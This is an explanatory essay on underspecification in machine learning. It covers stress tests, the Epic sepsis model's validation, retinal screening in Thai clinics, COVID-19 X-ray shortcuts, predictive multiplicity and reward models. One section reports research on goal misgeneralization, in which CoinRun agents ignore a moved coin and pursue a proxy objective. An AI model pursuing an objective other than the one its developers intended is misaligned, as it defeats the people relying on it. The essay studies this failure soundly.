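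In the simulation, the answer depended on the value of D from which the fitting algorithm started. Two fits to the same early data could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The equations and the counts were correct, but the assumption that early counts are enough to determine both β and D was false.

Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence. Studies of the virus in patients narrow down D, and data on how often people meet narrow down β.

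Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to train a neural network and a set of decision trees to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. Doctors expect survival to stay level or fall as the cancer's stage rises, all else being equal. Both models' predictions violated this expectation, and their curves of predicted survival against stage looked very different from each other. The team surveyed clinicians about which features should move the prediction in only one direction, then built the answers into the tree model as constraints without reducing its performance.

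That result also helps with diagnosis. If developers can impose an expectation without lowering the held-out score, models that met it were probably already in F*. Forcing the pneumonia model to treat asthma as a danger would likely have lowered its held-out score, because the hospital records contradicted the doctors. A team that saw the score fall might have dropped the constraint, even though the doctors were right.

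### Three kinds of stress test

A *stress test* checks one stated expectation about a model's behaviour that the held-out test does not check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

In a stratified test, developers split ordinary test examples by some attribute and compare the groups' scores. The invented company could have done this if it had recorded where each pedestrian stood. In a shifted test, developers measure average performance on examples that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in odd positions. In a contrastive test, they change something about a single input and check how the output changes. For example, an engineer could edit a street scene so that the same person stands twenty metres from the crossing, then check whether the detector still finds the person.

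These tests can check only expectations that someone has already thought of, so other researchers have built methods that search automatically for groups on which the model fails.

For their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard recognition network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and trained 30 copies further on ImageNet with different seeds and starting values. They tested all the copies on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to ImageNet's test pictures. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest corruption setting.

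| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out test. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best of 50 copies would typically score about ten points higher than the worst. The held-out scores were not useful for predicting which copy would do best, because their correlation with the scores on corrupted images was too weak to distinguish from zero.

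Yet the average drop in accuracy is much larger than the spread between copies. Every ResNet copy probably lost around 50 points on pixelated images, whatever its seed, and all the copies did about equally badly on ObjectNet. By the retraining criterion, most of that drop does not come from chance details of training. But D'Amour and colleagues say that changing seeds explores only a small part of F*, so underspecification might also explain some of the shared drop.

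Models with similar accuracy on ObjectNet also disagree about many of its pictures. On average, two ResNet copies gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures showing the same kinds of object. Some of the increase is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones.

The genetic experiment used much simpler models. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so researchers usually sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The choice makes little difference to predictions for people like those in the training data. It may matter a great deal in a different population, because a variant that affects eye pressure and one that merely accompanies it can occur together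 less often there.

D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores from a mostly British group in the UK Biobank, a large health database, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. All the scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. A score that used the standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than the others on British participants but no better on non-British ones.

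The low correlation means that a developer who has already narrowed the choice to good scores can't use the British results to pick one for other people. It doesn't mean that accuracy in one population is irrelevant to accuracy in another, because when 1,000 scores perform almost identically in one group, there is hardly any variation to correlate with their accuracy elsewhere.

Perhaps the clearest case comes from a contrastive test of 100 models that score how similar two sentences are. Researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version to this task 20 times. All 100 models agreed well with human judgements on the held-out test, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each model score "a doctor is walking" against "a man is walking" and against "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. If a model had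 learned nothing about gender and jobs, the two scores would be equal on average. The difference between them correlated with the actual share of women in each American profession at 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others.

The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten classifiers of eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data, but that test had only 287 images. For ten classifiers of skin conditions, chance could explain the extra variation in most of the skin types tested.

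The results of even a well-made stress test may not carry over to another problem. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined public benchmarks that test whether a model relies on misleading cues, and found that the training methods that did best on some did poorly on others. They advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

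### An agent that runs past the coin

Some models choose actions instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game, CoinRun, for testing whether agents can handle levels they haven't practised on. The game generates as many levels as researchers want, with different obstacles and enemies. The agent's character always starts on the far left, and the only reward is for reaching a coin on the far right.

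Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as though it had a different objective from the one in training.

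The agent was rewarded for touching the coin. Because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, a reward for reaching that end would have been earned on the same levels. New levels from the same generator have the coin in the same place, so an agent that pursued either goal would have got a perfect score on a held-out test.

Agents sometimes hit a moved coin by accident, so collecting it in many levels doesn't show that an agent has even partly learned to look for coins. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that an ordinary trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%. The remaining difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

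Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds, even though the training levels did not favour running right over fetching the coin. The training algorithm produced the same result each time, probably because moving right is easier to learn than finding a coin. The retraining criterion would wrongly classify this as a structural failure, because the copies shared the defect. Variation between copies is therefore good evidence that the data have left something open, but a lack of variation is only weak evidence that they haven't.

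A little variety in the right feature of the training data can solve the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for its agent to cope with coins anywhere.

But the amount needed differs between tasks. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. CoinRun's levels were already extremely varied, but the obstacles changed while the coin's position stayed the same, so the variety did not help separate R from R′.

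Sometimes it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is a failure depends on whether its developers cared about colour or shape, which they didn't have to decide during training because the target was both yellow and a line.

### When accuracy on new data follows the old

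A large body of evidence seems to suggest that a model's test score does predict its accuracy on data from other sources. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on data from a different source. With both axes rescaled, the points usually fell close to a straight line.

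On a new test set that other researchers built to imitate ImageNet's, the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models (R² = 0.996). On satellite photographs from later years, scored on the world region where each model did worst, R² was 0.984. Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but rarely off it. In these cases, a developer who improves the held-out score can expect better results on the new data too.

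Underspecification and these straight lines can coexist. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong, and over that range the held-out score is a very good guide. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly identical scores. Points that lie close to a line across the whole plot can still show no clear trend within a tenth of a percentage point of held-out score. Accuracy is also an average, so two models at the same point on the line can fail on different people.

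The lines were also usually below the diagonal, so accuracy on new data was predictable but lower. Finding out how much lower requires labelled examples from the new setting, and anyone who has enough of them can test the model directly.

Miller and colleagues' theory helps to explain when a line should appear. They consider two classes of inputs whose features follow bell curves around different averages. In the new setting, the distance between the averages changes by a factor α, the spread by a factor γ, and the averages also shift in a random direction. If Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, then with many features

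Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.7, for example, one model's accuracy falls from 95% to about 88% and another's falls from 80% to about 72%, so their order stays the same.

The result requires the shift to be independent of the model. D'Amour and colleagues instead took simple neural networks with the same test error and chose a small shift to harm one of them. That network's error roughly tripled, while the others' barely changed.

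Shifts in real use fall somewhere between random and malicious. If a model relies on white stripes to find pedestrians, for example, a city without crossings removes that cue, so the shift is not independent of the model. The straight line is therefore probably least reliable when some models have absorbed a dataset's implicit assumption and others haven't.

Miller and colleagues found such a case in models trained to recognise tumours in small patches of breast tissue from several hospitals. They then tested the models on images from another hospital, which had different staining and imaging. Among models that were 95% accurate on held-out patches, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Making strong random changes to the training images, a common way to make models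 less sensitive to appearance, reduced it considerably.

In some conditions, the line slopes downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour gave a weak clue to the label. The researchers also made some of the training labels wrong. In the new test set, the labels were correct and the colour was a weaker clue. Models that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The same reversal occurred with satellite images.

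When the researchers stopped training on the satellite images before the models had fitted all the wrong labels, higher test scores again went with higher scores in the new setting, so label noise alone did not cause the problem. Developers who stop training early or clean their labels may avoid it, but they would need labelled data from the new setting to be sure.

### Measuring how much equally good models disagree

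When several models have nearly equal test scores, developers can still find out where the models disagree. Statisticians call the set of such models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It is essentially F* with an explicit tolerance.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a simple measure for yes-or-no predictions. If n₁ models in a Rashomon set of size n predict "yes" for a person x and n₀ predict "no", the conflict ratio is

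c(x) = min(n₀, n₁) / n

A person's ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The dataset's δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose ratio exceeds a chosen level δ.

Developers can't list every good model of a complicated type, so they have to train a sample of them. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how best to do this on artificial data in which half the cases were toss-ups. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same examples, varying only the seed and the settings, and the trees largely agreed even about the toss-ups. Just 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of the data, came much closer to the true level of disagreement. In an experiment with American census data, models also disagreed least when they were all trained on the same data sample. A team that checks for disagreement only by changing seeds will probably underestimate it.

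However, they used a generous tolerance, counting any model within ten percentage points of the best as comparable. In the census experiment, a model with 68% accuracy could be grouped with one with 78%. Some of the conflict may therefore come from models that a developer would have rejected.

The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers during training, can also affect what the model learns. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate. They compared four types of network and three optimizers on 564,795 held-out observations. Most pairs of configurations had statistically indistinguishable errors.

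The team then started pairs of networks from identical values and trained them on the same data in the same order, changing only the optimizer. The sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of a typical forecast error, but their predictions differed by 5–17% of it. In eleven of twelve comparisons, predictions differed more between the two optimizers than between repeated runs with either one. These differences affected decisions when the researchers used the forecasts to choose shares. The amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar returns for their risk.

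Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use disagreement to decide which cases a person should review. They combine several models from the Rashomon set, then check how firmly the group favours one answer and how much each model's output changes when the input changes slightly. This let far fewer wrong predictions through without review than checking a single model did, but sent moderately more cases to people. They warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer, which nobody would then review.

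Agreement between models can be very good at ranking accuracy on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict accuracy without labels, including one based on how often models agree with each other. The rank correlation between that method's predictions and the actual accuracy was 0.926 on a set of drawings and other renderings of ImageNet objects, and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. But even when the ranking of overall accuracy is good, there can be a group of inputs on which all the models agree and are wrong.

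### When a coding model settles on one reading

The same difficulty arises when language models write programs, although here the gap is in the user's request. For example, someone might ask for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words, without saying whether decimals count. Several research groups have built tools that use a model to generate many versions of the program, run them all and compare their outputs. If the versions behave differently, the tool treats the request as unclear and can ask the user to clarify it.

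Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption behind these tools. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025, on three collections of programming tasks. One collection, MBPP, has 378 short Python problems, each of which other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Richter and Papadakis sampled up to ten programs per task and counted two programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input.

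Unclear requests made the models' programs more varied on average. But on 50–73% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, all ten programs behaved identically, which Richter and Papadakis call *semantic collapse*. This is harmless if the programs do what the user meant. However, on 23–55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of the original tasks.

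On the list problem, which comes from the original collection, the models consistently returned the largest number, whether or not it was whole, but the problem's tests required the largest whole number. A tool that triggers a clarifying question only when the programs disagree would not have triggered one here.

The researchers also simulated the question-asking tools, using a second language model to play a user who knew the intended program. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36% to 51%, still far below the 76% it achieved on the original wording. For 23% of the tasks, the model delivered a wrong program without asking anything. When it did ask, its questions could cover only differences between the programs it had written. If two programs shared a basic misunderstanding of the task but handled an empty list differently, the model might ask only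 about empty lists.

These rates depend on the definition of "wrong", which was any behaviour that differed from what the original task intended. A sensible reading of a deliberately ambiguous request could therefore count as an error. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder competition problems, up to 32% of the original tasks led to the same wrong behaviour every time, and making the descriptions less clear hardly changed the figure. Many of those failures probably happened more because the problems were hard than because the model misread them. The altered requests were also artificial, and newer models may ask for clarification more readily.

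Sampling more programs helps to some extent. On the original MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's rate of consistent wrong answers fell from 20% with five samples to 11% with ten and 8.5% with 25. If all k samples agree, a developer can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one differing is below ε when

k ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − ε)

For ε = 1%, that takes about 300 samples per task, which would cost roughly $390 for the 378 MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the calculation bounds the chance that the model would write something different, but not the chance that the user wanted something different.

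## How do hidden assumptions lead to improper use?

Someone who asks a language model for a program can usually run it and see whether it does what they wanted. A hospital that buys a risk score can't check it as quickly, because it may take thousands of patients to show that the score doesn't work there. If an assumption in the score's training data doesn't hold at that hospital, the hospital uses the score improperly without anyone noticing.

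The mismatch can be in the population or period, when users apply a model to people unlike those in its training data or to later records. It can be in the workflow, when the model runs at a point where its inputs are missing or its answers come too late. Or it can be in the question, when users want to know something the model cannot learn from its training data, as can happen when the labels are proxies.

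These kinds of mismatch need different remedies. Retraining on local records may help with a new population, but it does little for a hospital whose warnings arrive after treatment has begun. It can be hard to tell which kind caused a failure.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model reads a patient's electronic record several times an hour and produces a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it from records of 405,000 patient visits or stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

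Any hospital outside the training data that switched on Epic's sepsis model assumed that its own patients and records were similar enough to those the model was trained on. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone published an independent check.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% of patients overall. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

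In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's objection that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first. That objection applies to the numbers of alerts and missed cases, but not to the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Epic also objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently than it had, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The researchers agreed that the difference mattered. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, says that Epic's training data counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. Epic's definition was also out of date, because the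 current international definition, Sepsis-3, did not exist when Epic developed the first model, as the company told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures doesn't show how much the change of hospital mattered, because the definition of sepsis changed too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) allows a better comparison because it applied the same definition, Sepsis-3, to 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so its performance does vary widely by site.

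That study was mainly about version 2, which Epic released in 2022 and each of the four systems had tuned on its own past patients. Version 2 did better than the first version at every site, but its performance still varied between sites.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
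| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both sites used the same product.

Some of the variation in AUC probably comes from which patients are included. Most people who visit an emergency department go home the same day, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General Hospital's network, where 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In the four-system study, the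 AUC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted about five hours.

The last row of the table shows a newer hidden assumption, that a hospital will have a complete blood count for each patient within an hour of arrival. Epic found that version 2's scores were unreliable in the first hour without one and advised users to disregard them. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count. At Michigan they were 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the threshold that catches 60% of cases catches only

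0.60 × (1 − 0.301) = 42%

At Emory the same calculation gives 54%. Few of these patients could have had much warning from any model, but a hospital that read only the AUC would not know that it excluded them. Epic had stated this limitation. The number of patients affected depended on how quickly each hospital drew blood, which the hospital could have checked in its own records before turning on the model.

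### Warnings that come after the doctor's suspicion

Singh also points out that Epic's training data dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The first model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by recognizing that a doctor was already worried. The hospital would learn nothing from such a warning.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested for this on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. It took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, measured the AUC, and repeated this with earlier cut-offs.

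| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Until the first order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Every row uses the same hospital and model, so a change of population can't explain the fall in AUC. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Many of the scores in the middle row therefore came after doctors had begun to act.

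Copying the doctors doesn't account for the whole drop, because prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when there is less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the last figure, because patients who never became ill could have days of scores to take a maximum from.

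Even so, the check is easy to repeat for anyone with access to the times of each score and each order, which hospitals already store. Wong, Currey and colleagues repeated it for version 2 and found that the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture of blood or another body fluid. When the model was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site.

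Dutta and colleagues got a more mixed result. Leaving out scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but leaving out those after the first lactate test lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure, which rises when sepsis is more common among the patients compared, also went up. The restriction therefore probably changed which patients were compared, so the lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the lactate order.

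### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if untreated. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and send the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who typically replies after one or two weeks. Google developed a model that could grade a photograph while the patient was still in the clinic.

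The deep learning system for grading diabetic retinopathy had already done well on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Raumviboonsuk, Chotcomwongse et al., 2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national programme, so the population was about right for use in Thai clinics. But all of those images were gradable, meaning clear enough for someone to judge. The results therefore applied to a clinic only if its nurses could usually take pictures that clear.

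Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying a deep learning system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). Its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to an April 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*.

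Patients with rejected images were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs that they thought showed a healthy eye. The system also had to upload every picture, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

Rejected photographs can change the results of a screening programme even when its model is accurate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need a specialist, and that on clear photographs the model refers 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. The model rejects one photograph in five, whether or not the patient needs a specialist, and the clinic refers everyone whose photograph the model rejects.

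| | All photographs clear | One in five rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients referred | 90 | 92 |
| Healthy patients referred | 45 | 216 |
| Total referrals | 135 | 308 |

A test on gradable images would give the same 90% and 5% in both columns. But almost five times as many healthy people have to travel to a specialist in the second column, even though the programme is meant to save specialists' time.

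Counting rejected photographs at each clinic for a week, before the results affected anyone, would have exposed most of this problem. The field study was in a sense such a check, since Google ran it under medical supervision before wider use. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patients' records, so that these patients were no longer referred automatically.

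*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme, found that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people will need an appointment.

### X-rays that reveal where they came from

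Developers can also train a model for a task that its dataset can't support. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams wanted to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Few hospitals had published images of both infected and uninfected patients, so the teams often combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of other people from an older one.

Let y = 1 if a patient has COVID-19, and let s be the collection an image came from. If every infected patient is in collection A and everyone else is in collection B, then

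P(y = 1 | s = A) = 1 and P(y = 1 | s = B) = 0

Training a model on X-rays of sick patients from one collection and healthy patients from another assumes that images from the two collections would look alike if the patients had the same health. If they don't, a model that recognizes the collection will get every training label right without learning anything about the disease. It will also pass a held-out test in which the sick and healthy patients are split between the collections in the same way. At a hospital where one machine takes all the X-rays, the images no longer differ by source, so the model has no useful signal for telling sick patients from healthy ones.

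In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained models on data combined in this way. The models did very well on held-out images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. They relied partly on features such as the markers printed on X-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders. Paullada and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a model detected pneumonia from marks that individual hospitals put on their images.

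In *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed 62 papers and found that none of the models was ready for clinical use. Several teams had used a public set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as their examples of patients without COVID-19. A model could distinguish these from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 by the size of the chest.

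Developers can catch this fairly easily by removing the part of the input that should matter and training the model again, a technique that Paullada and colleagues discuss for language datasets. If a model trained on X-rays with the lungs blacked out still "detects" COVID-19, it must be using something else. Developers can also test the model on infected and uninfected patients from a single hospital that was not in the training data. This is stronger evidence, although the infected patients may still differ from the others in irrelevant ways, such as being too ill to stand for the X-ray.

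Researchers sometimes ask a question that probably no dataset could answer. Paullada and colleagues describe a model that seemed to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. The project had assumed that orientation shows in a face, but an audit found that the model had picked up on stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation.

### What a silent trial can show

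In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on its current patients and stores the results without showing them to the staff providing care. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial makes the model use whatever is in the system at that moment, including blanks and late entries. The hospital can also count how many alerts the model would have sent.

Before deciding whether to use version 2 of the sepsis model, Dutta and colleagues tested it without showing clinicians the scores. They had trained it on about 250,000 of their own patient encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 82.4% of cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition, typically 3.4 hours ahead. Staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

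They also scored the same predictions against two other definitions that American authorities use. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of encounters had sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. The figures were 2.0% and 0.85 under the second definition, and 1.2% and 0.94 under the third. A hospital that buys the model to improve its official quality ratings could therefore get different results from one that judges it by Sepsis-3.

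How researchers count alerts also affects how well a model appears to perform. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 when each hospital stay counts once, but only 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. Counting each prediction gave roughly 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alarm.

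A model's accuracy is harder to measure once the model is in use. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis. Suppose that 20 of 100 flagged patients would have met the definition without any alert. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more of them, whose organs are failing for some other reason, the model's precision appears to rise from 20% to 30%. Alerts can also make precision appear too low, if prompt treatment stops flagged patients from ever meeting the definition.

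Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that their study has this problem, because the four health systems were already acting on version 2's alerts. They argue the effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change and the sites had previously used alerts from version 1. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

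A silent trial avoids that feedback but doesn't correct faulty labels. If doctors overlook a patient's sepsis and never order antibiotics, the patient counts as healthy and a correct warning counts as a false alarm, even though a warning would help these patients most. A silent trial also covers only the months in which it runs. Dutta and colleagues' trial ended in August, before the winter season for respiratory infections.

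A silent trial also can't show what people will do with the results. In Thailand, it could have shown how many photographs were rejected and how long uploads took, but not that nurses would retake pictures, or whether a patient who had already lost a morning's work would travel to a second appointment. To learn whether a sepsis model saves lives, researchers need to compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't.

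### Is improper use the user's fault?

Epic responded to its critics by putting much of the responsibility on hospitals, saying that each health system had to set its own thresholds and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. This argument has some merit, because a hospital knows when its staff draw blood and what they can do about an alert, and Epic can't know these things for hundreds of customers. But Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally.

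But whether a hospital is to blame depends on what it could have known. To recognize the timing problem in the first sepsis model, a buyer had to know that Epic had dated sepsis from the doctor's intervention, realize that this could make late warnings look accurate, and have analysts who could compare scores with order times. Even for a customer who knew the definition, its consequences were far from obvious. The University of Michigan, which had the data and the specialists, published its first evaluation in 2021 but did not publish the test against treatment times until 2024. A small hospital could hardly have been expected to do the same work before signing a contract.

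Ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as evidence accumulates. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, even though several studies had found that it performed poorly and a replacement had been available for about three years. Its accuracy varied so much by site that some of them may have had good local results, but those that hadn't checked could have known they needed to.

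The nurses in Thailand had much less control. They knew the light was poor, but they had not chosen the quality threshold and could not lower it. Google's researchers knew about the threshold and could have measured the light. Neither group understood the whole problem until someone watched the system in use, and only the developer could arrange that.

The developers of the COVID-19 X-ray models were using datasets that other people had built. A team that merged two collections itself could have asked whether a model might tell them apart. This was harder for teams that downloaded an already merged collection. Roberts and colleagues found that people had combined public datasets and republished them under new names, so a team could unknowingly train and test on the same images. A doctor using the finished model would have had even less chance to discover that the uninfected patients in its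 training data were small children.

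## What do preference data tell a language model that its written spec does not?

Some of the labels used to train a language model are harder to check than a diagnosis. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the one that seems better, and no later event can show whether the choice was right. Developers call records of these choices *preference data*. Some developers also write a *model spec*, a document that describes how their language model should behave.

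A spec can list several aims without ranking them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". The first fits a principle of being helpful, and the second fits a principle of referring people to experts. If a spec includes both principles without ranking them, the person who picks an answer decides which comes first, and the language model learns from that choice.

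### How choices become a reward

Raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers a language model might give. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, which assigns a number r(a) to any answer a. The usual method assumes a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, each should win half the time. An answer whose reward is one unit higher should win 73% of comparisons, and a three-unit lead should raise that to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

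The developers then adjust the language model itself by reinforcement learning, so that its answers maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

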